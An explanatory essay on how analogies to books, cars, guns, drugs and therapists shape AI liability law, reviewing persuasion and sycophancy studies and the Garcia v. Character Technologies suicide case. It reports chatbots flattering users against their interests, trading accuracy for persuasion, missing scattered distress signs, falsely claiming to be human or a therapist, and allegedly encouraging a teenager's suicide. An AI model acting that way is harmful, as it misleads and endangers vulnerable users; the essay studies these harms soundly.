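# Cars, Guns, Drugs, Media and Therapists as Analogies for AI Liability

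## How an analogy becomes a liability rule

AI liability is the law that decides who pays when an artificial intelligence system contributes to an injury, a death or a crime. Legislatures have written some rules specifically for AI, but much of this law is borrowed from older law. Courts, and often legislators, start from something that already has rules, such as a book, a car, a gun, a medicine, a therapist or an employee. They treat the AI system as relevantly similar and apply those rules to it.

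The choice of analogy matters because each one brings a different liability rule. Suppose a man who has stopped sleeping tells a chatbot his neighbour is poisoning his water. The chatbot replies that the suspicion makes sense and spends three weeks helping him keep a log of evidence. He then attacks the neighbour, who survives and sues the chatbot's company. If the chatbot is like a book, the neighbour will probably get nothing, since American courts have mostly refused to make publishers pay for what readers do with a book's ideas. If it is like a car, the company is liable if a design defect led to the attack. If it is like a gun, a 2005 federal statute blocks most suits against makers and sellers over crimes other people commit with their products, which leaves the neighbour with a claim against the man. If it is like a drug, the company's main duty is to warn, usually through the prescribing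 doctor, so the case depends on what the company disclosed and to whom. If it is like a therapist, the company owes care to the man and, in many American states, must also act to protect an identifiable person he seriously threatens, so the case depends mainly on what he typed about his neighbour.

### Reasoning from a settled case

A lawyer who argues by analogy finds a settled case, identifies the feature that justified its rule, and asks whether the new case shares that feature. Identifying the feature is the hard part, because any two things share countless features and only a few explain the rule.

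Cars themselves came into American liability law this way. Donald MacPherson was hurt when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and under the older rule a manufacturer generally owed care only to its direct buyers. New York's highest court had made an exception in 1852, when it held a drug wholesaler liable to someone who had not bought from him, because he had sold belladonna, a poison, in a jar labelled as extract of dandelion. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the same court reasoned that the exception covered more than poisons. It applied to anything that would surely endanger life if made carelessly, if the seller knew that people other than the buyer would use it. A car met both conditions, so Buick owed MacPherson care. The dissenting chief judge compared the car to a horse-drawn carriage instead. He argued that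 a bad wheel was no more dangerous on a car going eight miles an hour than on a carriage, and that in the leading coach case the injured man had lost. Both judges reasoned by analogy but disagreed about which feature mattered.

### The terms of a lawsuit

Most claims over AI injuries belong to tort law, which lets an injured person claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. The most common tort is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A negligence claim fails unless the defendant had a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards the particular person who was hurt. A driver owes this duty to other people on the road. Lawyers use analogies to answer questions such as whether a chatbot company owes it to its user's neighbour.

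Strict liability needs no proof of carelessness. A firm that blasts rock with dynamite generally pays for the damage however careful it was.

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for harm from defective products. A design defect is a danger in every unit that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. To prove one, the neighbour's lawyers would typically have to describe a better chatbot, perhaps one that stops agreeing with a user who reports a poisoning plot, and show that the company could have built it. Failure to warn means not telling users about a danger that the maker knew or should have known about. In design cases, product liability can differ little from negligence, though people often call it strict, because asking whether a reasonable alternative design existed is close to asking whether the designers took reasonable care. A court may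 also have to decide first whether a chatbot, or the text it produces, is a product at all.

Whatever the theory, the injured person must prove causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct or product, and that the link between the two is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. If the man already meant to attack his neighbour, the claim fails on the first point. Even if he did not, it may fail on the second, because courts sometimes treat another person's deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation. The injured person may also have two companies to sue, the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which puts it to use or offers it to others.

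### How a chatbot composes a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply ends. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

Those probabilities depend first on training. The developer adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model predicts a huge body of text well, then adjusts them again towards answers that human raters or other models score highly. The probabilities also depend on the company's instructions, which the software places before the user's first message and which the user normally does not see. At each turn, the software feeds the earlier messages back to the model, so the twentieth reply can depend on the first complaint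 about the water. Some products add stored memory, which consists of notes from previous conversations that the software inserts into new ones. Nobody at the company writes the reply, and usually nobody reads it before the user does. But the developer controls the training, the deployer often writes the instructions, and the user supplies most of the conversation, which is one reason each party to a lawsuit can blame another.

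Lawyers who say that a chatbot is unlike a book or a car often say that it is interactive. Interactivity is a two-way exchange in which each output depends on what the user said before and shapes what the user says next. The word tends to cover several properties that are better kept apart:

- Responsiveness: the system composes a new answer to each thing a user says.
- Personalization: the system adapts its output to what it knows or infers about a particular user.
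- Persuasion: the system's output causes a measurable change in what a person believes or does.
- Agency: the system chooses and carries out steps in the world that no person specified one by one.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. A novel can persuade a million readers without responding to any of them, a music service can personalize its suggestions without composing anything, and a program that deletes the wrong files while tidying a computer has agency but hasn't persuaded anyone. Persuasion also differs in kind from the other properties, because we can't determine it from a system's design and have to measure it, which experimenters have begun to do.

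### Fifty-five comparisons

Analogies influence policymakers well before a judge chooses a precedent, according to the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023). Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them by what they describe: what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works (an agent, a "stochastic parrot"), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what it is for (a companion, a weapon, a judge) and what it does to the world (a pollutant, a source of catastrophe). Each directs policymakers to different concerns. Someone who calls AI a therapist or other adviser will ask about confidentiality and whose interests it serves, while someone who calls it an animal will ask who is responsible for its behaviour. The list, which Maas did not mean to be exhaustive, omits books, cars and medicines.

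Maas describes five stages at which analogies affect policy. First, they influence what people invent and fund. Some have argued that engineers kept believing in electric vehicles in the early 2000s partly because they thought of them as computers on wheels. Second, analogies influence which academic fields study a technology, and third, whether its dangers reach the political agenda. Fourth, they make some remedies look natural. Officials who see AI as a product turn to product-safety law, and may then overlook risks that arise while a developer is still building the system, or rights violations that do not look like consumer harm. The fifth stage is the work of legislators and judges.

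Judges reason by analogy partly because extending an existing rule is easier than writing a new one, and because it lets people who disagree about the purposes of the law agree on a result. But they don't all choose the same comparison, and Maas borrows the phrase "battles of analogies" for the disputes that follow. In copyright suits over image generators, the artists called the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of their work, and critics replied that a model is more like an inspector who takes measurements of paintings. A similar dispute concerns Section 230, a 1996 American statute that protects online services from liability for what their users post. If a chatbot resembles a search engine, its maker might claim some of that protection, but if it counts as the author of its answers, the maker could be liable for them.

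Maas holds that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suited to a purpose. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) instead want regulators to move away from analogies. In *The Digital Gorilla*, they describe an "analogy trap" in which regulators treat AI as a product, then as infrastructure, then as a platform, and end up with rules that overlap and conflict. They would treat some advanced systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, states and businesses. They compare the trap to the treatment of cryptocurrency, which American authorities class as property for tax, as a commodity for market regulation and, when it meets the test for an investment contract, as a security. This example supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, because tax officials and securities regulators have different purposes, and a comparison that helps one may be useless to the other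 without either being confused.

Maas's account is weakest on causation. For over a decade the American military described the internet as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, and Maas links that description to the creation of US Cyber Command. But generals might have wanted such a command whatever they called the internet. Separating a metaphor's effect from the influence of its users' interests takes an experiment.

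### What a metaphor does to a reader

The best-known experiments concern crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read a version that called crime a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one with the same statistics that called it a virus infecting the city. Among the "beast" readers, 74 per cent proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 per cent of the "virus" readers, who leaned more towards social reform. In a second experiment, the two versions differed by only one word, and the figures were 71 and 54 per cent. The difference disappeared when participants saw the word "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), by the same two psychologists, reports an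 effect even when people chose from a list of policies.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, however, found no effect of the metaphor in any of four experiments, the largest of which had 1,026 participants. They added a neutral version that called crime simply a "problem", and in two of the experiments they asked for people's preferences both before and after reading. In those two, people favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whatever the wording.

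Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of one policy on the list, neighbourhood watch, had changed. Earlier raters had classed it as enforcement, but new raters classed it as reform. With the policy reclassified, their own new data and those from the largest of the critics' experiments again showed a small effect, with 34 per cent of "beast" readers choosing enforcement against 30 per cent of "virus" readers. Reclassifying an answer to rescue a result invites suspicion, so the better evidence is a new experiment that left the disputed policy out, where the figures were 61 and 53 per cent. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 participants. They found the effect when they dropped answers that mixed reform and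 enforcement equally, about a quarter of the total, but no statistically significant effect when they counted those answers as the original study had. The influence is probably real, but much smaller than the first experiment suggested.

Research on AI itself is just as mixed. In the survey experiment *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as "Pandora's box". In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 12,000 metaphors from Americans and found that those who called AI a thief tended to trust it less, though the distrust may well have come before the metaphor. The study closest to liability, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), found almost no effect. Participants read about AI in human terms ("how they think")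 or mechanical ones, and ranked the user, the company and the AI system by responsibility for a harm. Across the two kinds of AI tested, the evidence favoured no difference in any ranking. A separate set of articles on AI catastrophe made readers more pessimistic about AI's effect on society but barely changed how they ranked the user and the company. However, no participant read that a chatbot is a car or a therapist, and a change of vocabulary is a weaker intervention than a comparison that comes with a liability rule.

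Judges also differ from these readers in that they hear rival comparisons from opposing lawyers and write down their reasons. Written reasons are better evidence of what influenced a decision than a survey answer, but they are imperfect. In the first crime experiment, only 3 per cent of participants named the metaphor as an influence, and most pointed to the statistics. A judge may likewise be influenced by a comparison without mentioning it, or may decide on other grounds and add the comparison afterwards.

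### Three questions for any comparison

Comparing an AI system with something older raises three questions. Which rule does the comparison import? Which property of the new thing does it hide? Is its influence on the rule documented or only inferred? In the Buick case, the imported rule was a duty of care towards people who had never dealt with the manufacturer. The comparison with mislabelled poison hid the fact that a car, unlike poison, is fairly safe when properly made, a difference the dissent emphasized. The influence is documented, because Cardozo's opinion starts from the poison case and builds its rule from it. For US Cyber Command, the connection between the metaphor and the institution is only inferred.

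## Experiments on conversation, personalization and persuasion

Whether interactivity sets chatbots apart from books is partly an empirical question. If interactive text changes people more than fixed text does, rules made for books may fit chatbots badly. Researchers can test for this difference by having some people hold a conversation and others read a fixed message, then comparing how much each group's opinions change.

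### A conversation against a fixed message

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. They instructed 19 language models, from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, to argue for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and rated the statement again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

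Other participants read a 200-word persuasive message that GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 had written. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 percentage points further than its message did, which made conversation 41 per cent more persuasive. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52 per cent. These figures imply that the messages moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

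This result favours conversation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of two-way exchange, because nine minutes of argument contain more material than 200 words. The amount of material mattered a great deal. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible, and no other rhetorical strategy worked as well.

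More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of claims were rated accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it was told to use information and 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot optimized in every way they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims probably did not cause the persuasion, since a model told to fabricate information became less accurate but no more persuasive. A lawyer alleging a design defect could still cite the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, because a developer decides whether to train a model for persuasion.

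*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of back-and-forth conversation. Across two experiments, 2,193 American participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. In the second experiment, some then discussed the theory with GPT-5.2 over several turns, others received a single message the model wrote in response to their reasons, and a control group chatted about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 in the control group. The researchers estimated that the single message had 79 per cent of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58 to 101 per cent, so the extra turns may have added a fair amount or nothing.

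Removing the evidence weakened persuasion far more than removing the back-and-forth did. In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, while a model instructed to persuade without facts or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8. Presenting the exchange as a debate or halving the length of the replies made no detectable difference, but the experiment could have detected only large differences.

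With a single tailored message, the model responds to what one person has just written, but there is no back-and-forth. The success of these messages suggests that responsiveness works mainly by finding the fact that addresses a person's particular reason. A printed book may contain the same fact but can't select it for the reader who needs it. It is unclear how much this selection adds, because neither study compared a tailored message with a generic one of the same length.

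### Personal data

Personalization adapts the argument to the user. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. They gave the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons, trained models on conversations that included this information along with nine demographic and political details, and trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 of a percentage point on average, and no method increased it by more than one point.

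Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, reported a much larger effect. They assigned 900 people to ten-minute debates on questions such as school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. Half the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81 per cent higher odds of drawing participants towards its side than a human opponent without it. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the figure does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81 per cent more people. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64 per cent of the time.

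That comparison changes both the opponent and the data. The effect of personalization alone is the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. The original article called that difference statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew the finding in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personal data raised the odds by 48.7 per cent, with a range from a 2.9 per cent decrease to a 127.6 per cent increase. That range is compatible with a large benefit, the tiny one in the British experiments, or none.

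Differences in the studies' designs may explain some of the remaining gap. Salvi's team told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which left little room for the many facts that persuaded people in Britain. Knowing the audience may help more when a model can make only one point. The debaters also argued an assigned side, so their messages revealed less about their own views than an ordinary conversation would, and the survey data may have made up for this.

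Later work has not settled the matter. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), a study of charity appeals, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so personalizing can make a system less persuasive when it guesses wrong about its user. Research was also scarce until recently; *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly tested personalization.

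### Human rivals and ordinary use

People also persuade each other, so comparing AI with human persuaders shows how much AI adds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with several kinds of people in text conversations with 6,923 participants. AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. It also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers, so it changed behaviour as well as survey answers.

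The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell to zero. Speed and volume therefore accounted for the AI's advantage over skilled people in this experiment, though the usual description of chatbots as interactive leaves them out.

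In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that a persuasive conversation took place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied something closer to everyday use. The researchers built a chatbot, gave participants four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

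Eight weeks with the covert chatbot shifted opinion by 0.034 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, while the single conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote, that is roughly 1 percentage point compared with 21. The covert chatbot mostly lacked opportunities to persuade. Even after the researchers added prompts to steer users towards economics, 40 per cent of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. This lack of opportunity is less reassuring about injuries, because a man who raises his fear of his neighbour every night gives the chatbot an opportunity to influence him each time.

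### Agreement and flattery

A chatbot may agree with such a man instead of persuading him to change his mind. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed what users had done or planned 49 per cent more often than people did. The team also selected posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge personal disputes, using only cases in which the community had found the writer in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

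Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the consequences. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply that either affirmed or criticized their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns. The affirming model left people more convinced that they were right, by 62 and 43 per cent in the reading experiments and 25 per cent in the live chat. It also made them less willing to apologize or repair the relationship, by 28, 21 and 10 per cent. Participants trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to use it again.

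A single fixed reply had larger effects than live conversation. This doesn't show that conversation weakens flattery, because the fixed reply was about an imagined quarrel, which is easier to reinterpret than a real one. But flattery can work without a long exchange, which counts against blaming the harm on interactivity alone.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest, what a stock would do or how much money to share with a stranger. Each participant first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together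 than those who did not. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had predicted the opposite.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot, and even slanted advice contained facts that users had not considered. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a more critical one, which is closer to what a court asks about a design defect. The two studies' results largely agree on the second comparison. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, the convergence shrank, although users still ended up no further apart than people without a chatbot. The results differ on demand, since users in the later study found the more flattering version less useful. Dividing money with a stranger is also very different from a family quarrel.

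Disclosure had little effect in several of these experiments, which matters for failure-to-warn claims. Cheng and colleagues told some readers that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, and found no significant difference in its effect on their judgment. Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the model would try to change their minds, and it still did. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a "Sponsored" label combined with a briefing that the chatbot would promote some products. The share of participants who picked a sponsored product was 5.7 points lower with both, at 55.5 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of these notices described a danger to the user, though, and a specific warning about harm might work better.

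### Loneliness and dependence

Most persuasion experiments end within an hour. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week randomized trial run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

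People who talked to the chatbot in either voice ended slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed, but this advantage disappeared with heavier use. Discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than free conversation did. Across the whole trial, participants became a little less lonely and spent a little less time with other people.

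The trial had no group without a chatbot, so its researchers could not say whether ChatGPT caused these overall changes. In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell over a week among people who used a companion chatbot, but it also fell in the control group.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the study. This result would be the most useful to someone suing a chatbot company, but it is the weakest evidence of cause, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum and lonely people may have talked more. Trials that vary the chatbot's behaviour may provide better evidence on dependence. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, cite a three-week experiment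 with 1,364 American adults. Participants given a deliberately sycophantic assistant ended up almost as willing to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family.

### Delusions

The most serious accusation is that chatbots drive people into psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions. The evidence is mainly individual cases. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, and press reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) cites a review of 17 possible cases reported in the media and cautions that they are not clinically validated. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) lists a medical case report of new-onset psychosis among its references.

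A case report can show that someone fell ill while using a chatbot, but not what would have happened without it. A person who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot more because of the illness. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) points out that radio and television featured in people's delusions in earlier decades without necessarily causing them. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With a billion weekly users, that would be about 700,000 people, but the estimate does not show how many were already ill.

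Researchers can hardly assign people at risk of psychosis to a chatbot that endorses their fears, so they rely on theory, simulated users and healthy volunteers. The leading theory, which *The Dynamics of Delusion* discusses, is a feedback loop in which the user offers a strange idea, the chatbot validates it, the user grows more certain and says something stronger, and the chatbot validates that too.

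*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically how this could mislead even a careful thinker. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, evidence should strengthen a hypothesis in proportion to how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Applying the rule this way gives a misleading result when the source selects evidence because it fits the hypothesis. Suppose the man with the neighbour thinks poisoning is as likely as not, and the chatbot helps him notice five things, each twice as likely if the poisoning is real. If he treats this biased sample as independent and fairly chosen evidence, correct reasoning will double his odds five times, from even to 32 to 1, or a probability of about 97 per cent.

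In the same paper, volunteers tried to work out a hidden rule behind number sequences. Those who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident in their own hypothesis on average, a small effect. Conlon and Schwardmann would reply that people who expect flattery discount it, and in their experiment frequent AI users' views converged more than those of infrequent users. The disagreement depends on whether users know that the evidence is slanted, and a person in the early stages of a delusion may struggle to notice.

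None of this shows that a different reply would have helped. *The Dynamics of Delusion* notes that the obvious alternative, contradicting a delusion, is often ineffective. A claimant who proposes a chatbot that stops agreeing as the safer design would need evidence that disagreeing with users, or referring them to a doctor, leads to better outcomes.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Companies train chatbots to recognize distress and direct people to help. A common criticism, that these safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, combines several effects. Peart and colleagues tested one of them, the gradual disclosure of distress. With three community mental health workers, they wrote nine scenarios in which a user asks for everyday help and mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version, all five signs appeared together in the twenty-first message,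 and in the other they were scattered across the conversation.

Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 responded as the support workers thought they should in 26 to 59 per cent of conversations when the signs came together, and in 3 to 6 per cent when the signs were scattered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 ranged from 68 to 97 per cent with the signs together and from 59 to 87 per cent with them scattered. Both versions ran for 21 turns, so length alone cannot explain the gap. The models failed to combine hints that were minor on their own. The man's lost sleep and his first remark about the water may have been hints of this kind.

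User pressure has an effect separate from that of conversation length. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers, found that failures over diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back on an answer. On length, *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes it as well documented that models perform worse as conversations grow, even within eight turns, but a general decline in performance need not mean that a particular safeguard has failed. Because the people in the scripted and simulated conversations were invented, these tests measure what chatbots write and cannot show whether a real user would have been harmed.

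### From average effects to injuries

Of the four properties that lawyers group under interactivity, persuasion has the strongest experimental support. It is also the property that books most clearly share, since even the 200-word message changed opinions. Responsiveness has moderate support, because conversation usually persuades people more than fixed text does, though this added effect is often smaller than the effect of the arguments themselves. Personalization has the weakest support of the three properties tested. The experiments provide no evidence on agency, because the chatbots could only write.

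A ten-point shift in political opinion on a survey scale does not injure the participant, and it may be an improvement if the argument was sound, as in the conspiracy experiments. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* warns against applying effect sizes from political persuasion to health. No survey experiment reproduces the motives, opportunities and illnesses involved in suicide and violence.

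Averages can also hide the people most likely to sue. If 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a trial with a thousand ordinary participants would include fewer than one of them on average. Researchers have good reason not to recruit more of them. In the live-chat experiment on sycophancy, Cheng, Lee and colleagues chose low-stakes conflicts to limit distress (2025 preprint). A small average effect could mean that everyone changed slightly, or that a few people changed a lot and most didn't change at all. The difference is crucial for a court deciding whether a chatbot caused one person's injury.

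Few studies compare a chatbot with a human adviser rather than a paid persuader. One exception, which Peart and colleagues describe, gave written mental-health scenarios to language models and to 16 therapists. The models responded inappropriately at least 20 per cent of the time on average, compared with 7 per cent for the therapists. However, in a British survey for the charity Mental Health UK, 24 per cent of those who had used a chatbot for their mental health gave long waits for support as a reason, so some of them might otherwise have had no adviser.

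## Books and games: Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk with chatbots that play characters. The company, Character Technologies, created some of the characters, and users create others by entering a name and a description. Sewell talked mainly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, and that October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the United States to sue an AI company for wrongful death over a child's suicide (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025).

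### What the mother alleged

The facts come from Garcia's complaint and were never tested at trial. Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando summarized the complaint in a May 2025 order on the defendants' request to dismiss the suit. A judge deciding such a request assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to a valid claim.

According to the complaint, Sewell became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, left the school basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character Daenerys Targaryen. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, but did not know about the app and blamed social media.

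At the time, the app was rated suitable for children 12 and over. An ellipsis appeared while a character was "typing", characters stuttered and said "Uhm", and many insisted they were real people when users asked. One character that Sewell talked to presented itself as a licensed therapist. Some of his exchanges were sexual. A chatbot also allegedly asked whether he "had a plan" for suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025).

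His parents took his phone away on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it and promised the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. Then he asked, what if he could come home right now? The chatbot answered, "please do my sweet king". He took his life moments later.

### The company's comparison

In its motion to dismiss, Character Technologies grouped the case with "earlier dismissed suits about music, movies, television, and video games" (quoted in Gary Rinkerman, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, 2026). Treating chatbots like these older media would bring them under a rule close to immunity. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits government interference with speech. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), it has also limited private lawsuits, because a court that orders someone to pay for what they said is using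 the power of the state.

The company also argued that its users have a right to receive speech and that a victory for Garcia would violate it, as AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* explains. In its reply brief, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the company added that listeners have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source". The legal scholar Eric Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that this approach let the company avoid saying who was speaking, an admission that could have hurt it in other cases, such as defamation suits.

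### The mushroom guide and its successors

The leading precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* identified as safe. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim because the ideas in a book are not a product, though its paper and print may be. Tyler Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, illustrates the distinction with a book whose binding explodes. The injured reader can sue over the explosion, but not over bad advice in the text.

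The court also rejected the negligence claim because the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The judges worried that people would stop writing about any activity that can hurt someone, such as cutting trees or keeping bees.

*Winter* is narrower than its reputation suggests. Putnam had neither written nor edited the guide, so the case concerned a distributor of someone else's text. The court also accepted earlier decisions that treated aeronautical charts as products, reasoning that a pilot uses a chart much as he uses a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. A court could liken a chatbot that recommends a mushroom to either the guide or a chart.

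The precedents on suicide and violence are closer to Garcia's facts. Courthouse News reported that the company cited two of them. In *Watters v. TSR*, Sheila Watters blamed Dungeons & Dragons for her son's death, saying he could no longer separate the game's fantasies from reality. The appeals court ruled against her in 1990, reasoning that the only practical way to keep such a game from every "mentally fragile" person would be to stop selling it.

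In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old sued over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution". A California appeals court held that the musician and his record company owed listeners no duty of care, since liability would push artists towards only the safest material. The court distinguished *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which California's highest court had upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest sent teenagers racing after a disc jockey. Two of them had forced another driver off the road, killing him. The *McCollum* court observed that Osbourne had recorded his song years earlier and had not interacted with particular listeners or urged them on in real time. One of the precedents Character Technologies cited therefore treated the absence of live interaction as a reason to deny liability.

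*Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002) extended the rule to video games. A mother claimed that Mortal Kombat had inspired a player to stab her son, and a federal judge in Connecticut held that the harm came from the game's expressive content, which was not a product. The judge added that a video game is protected speech if it conveys information or stirs emotion as films and books do, but not if it amounts to a digitized pinball machine.

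### Interactivity in the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court considered interactivity in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. California argued that games differ from books because the player takes part in the violence. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, thought this difference "more a matter of degree than of kind" and noted that children's books had for decades let readers choose what happened next. He also quoted Judge Richard Posner's view that all literature is interactive, since a good story makes readers identify with the characters and quarrel with them. The psychological studies did not persuade him, because they showed correlation rather than causation and the effects were small and similar to those of television cartoons.

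Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, voted against the law only because it defined violent games too vaguely. He thought the majority had been too quick to dismiss the possibility that playing a game is different from reading. He contrasted someone reading about the murder in *Crime and Punishment* with a player whose avatar has the player's own face and who must decide whether to kill. He also urged judges to be cautious about technology they did not yet understand well.

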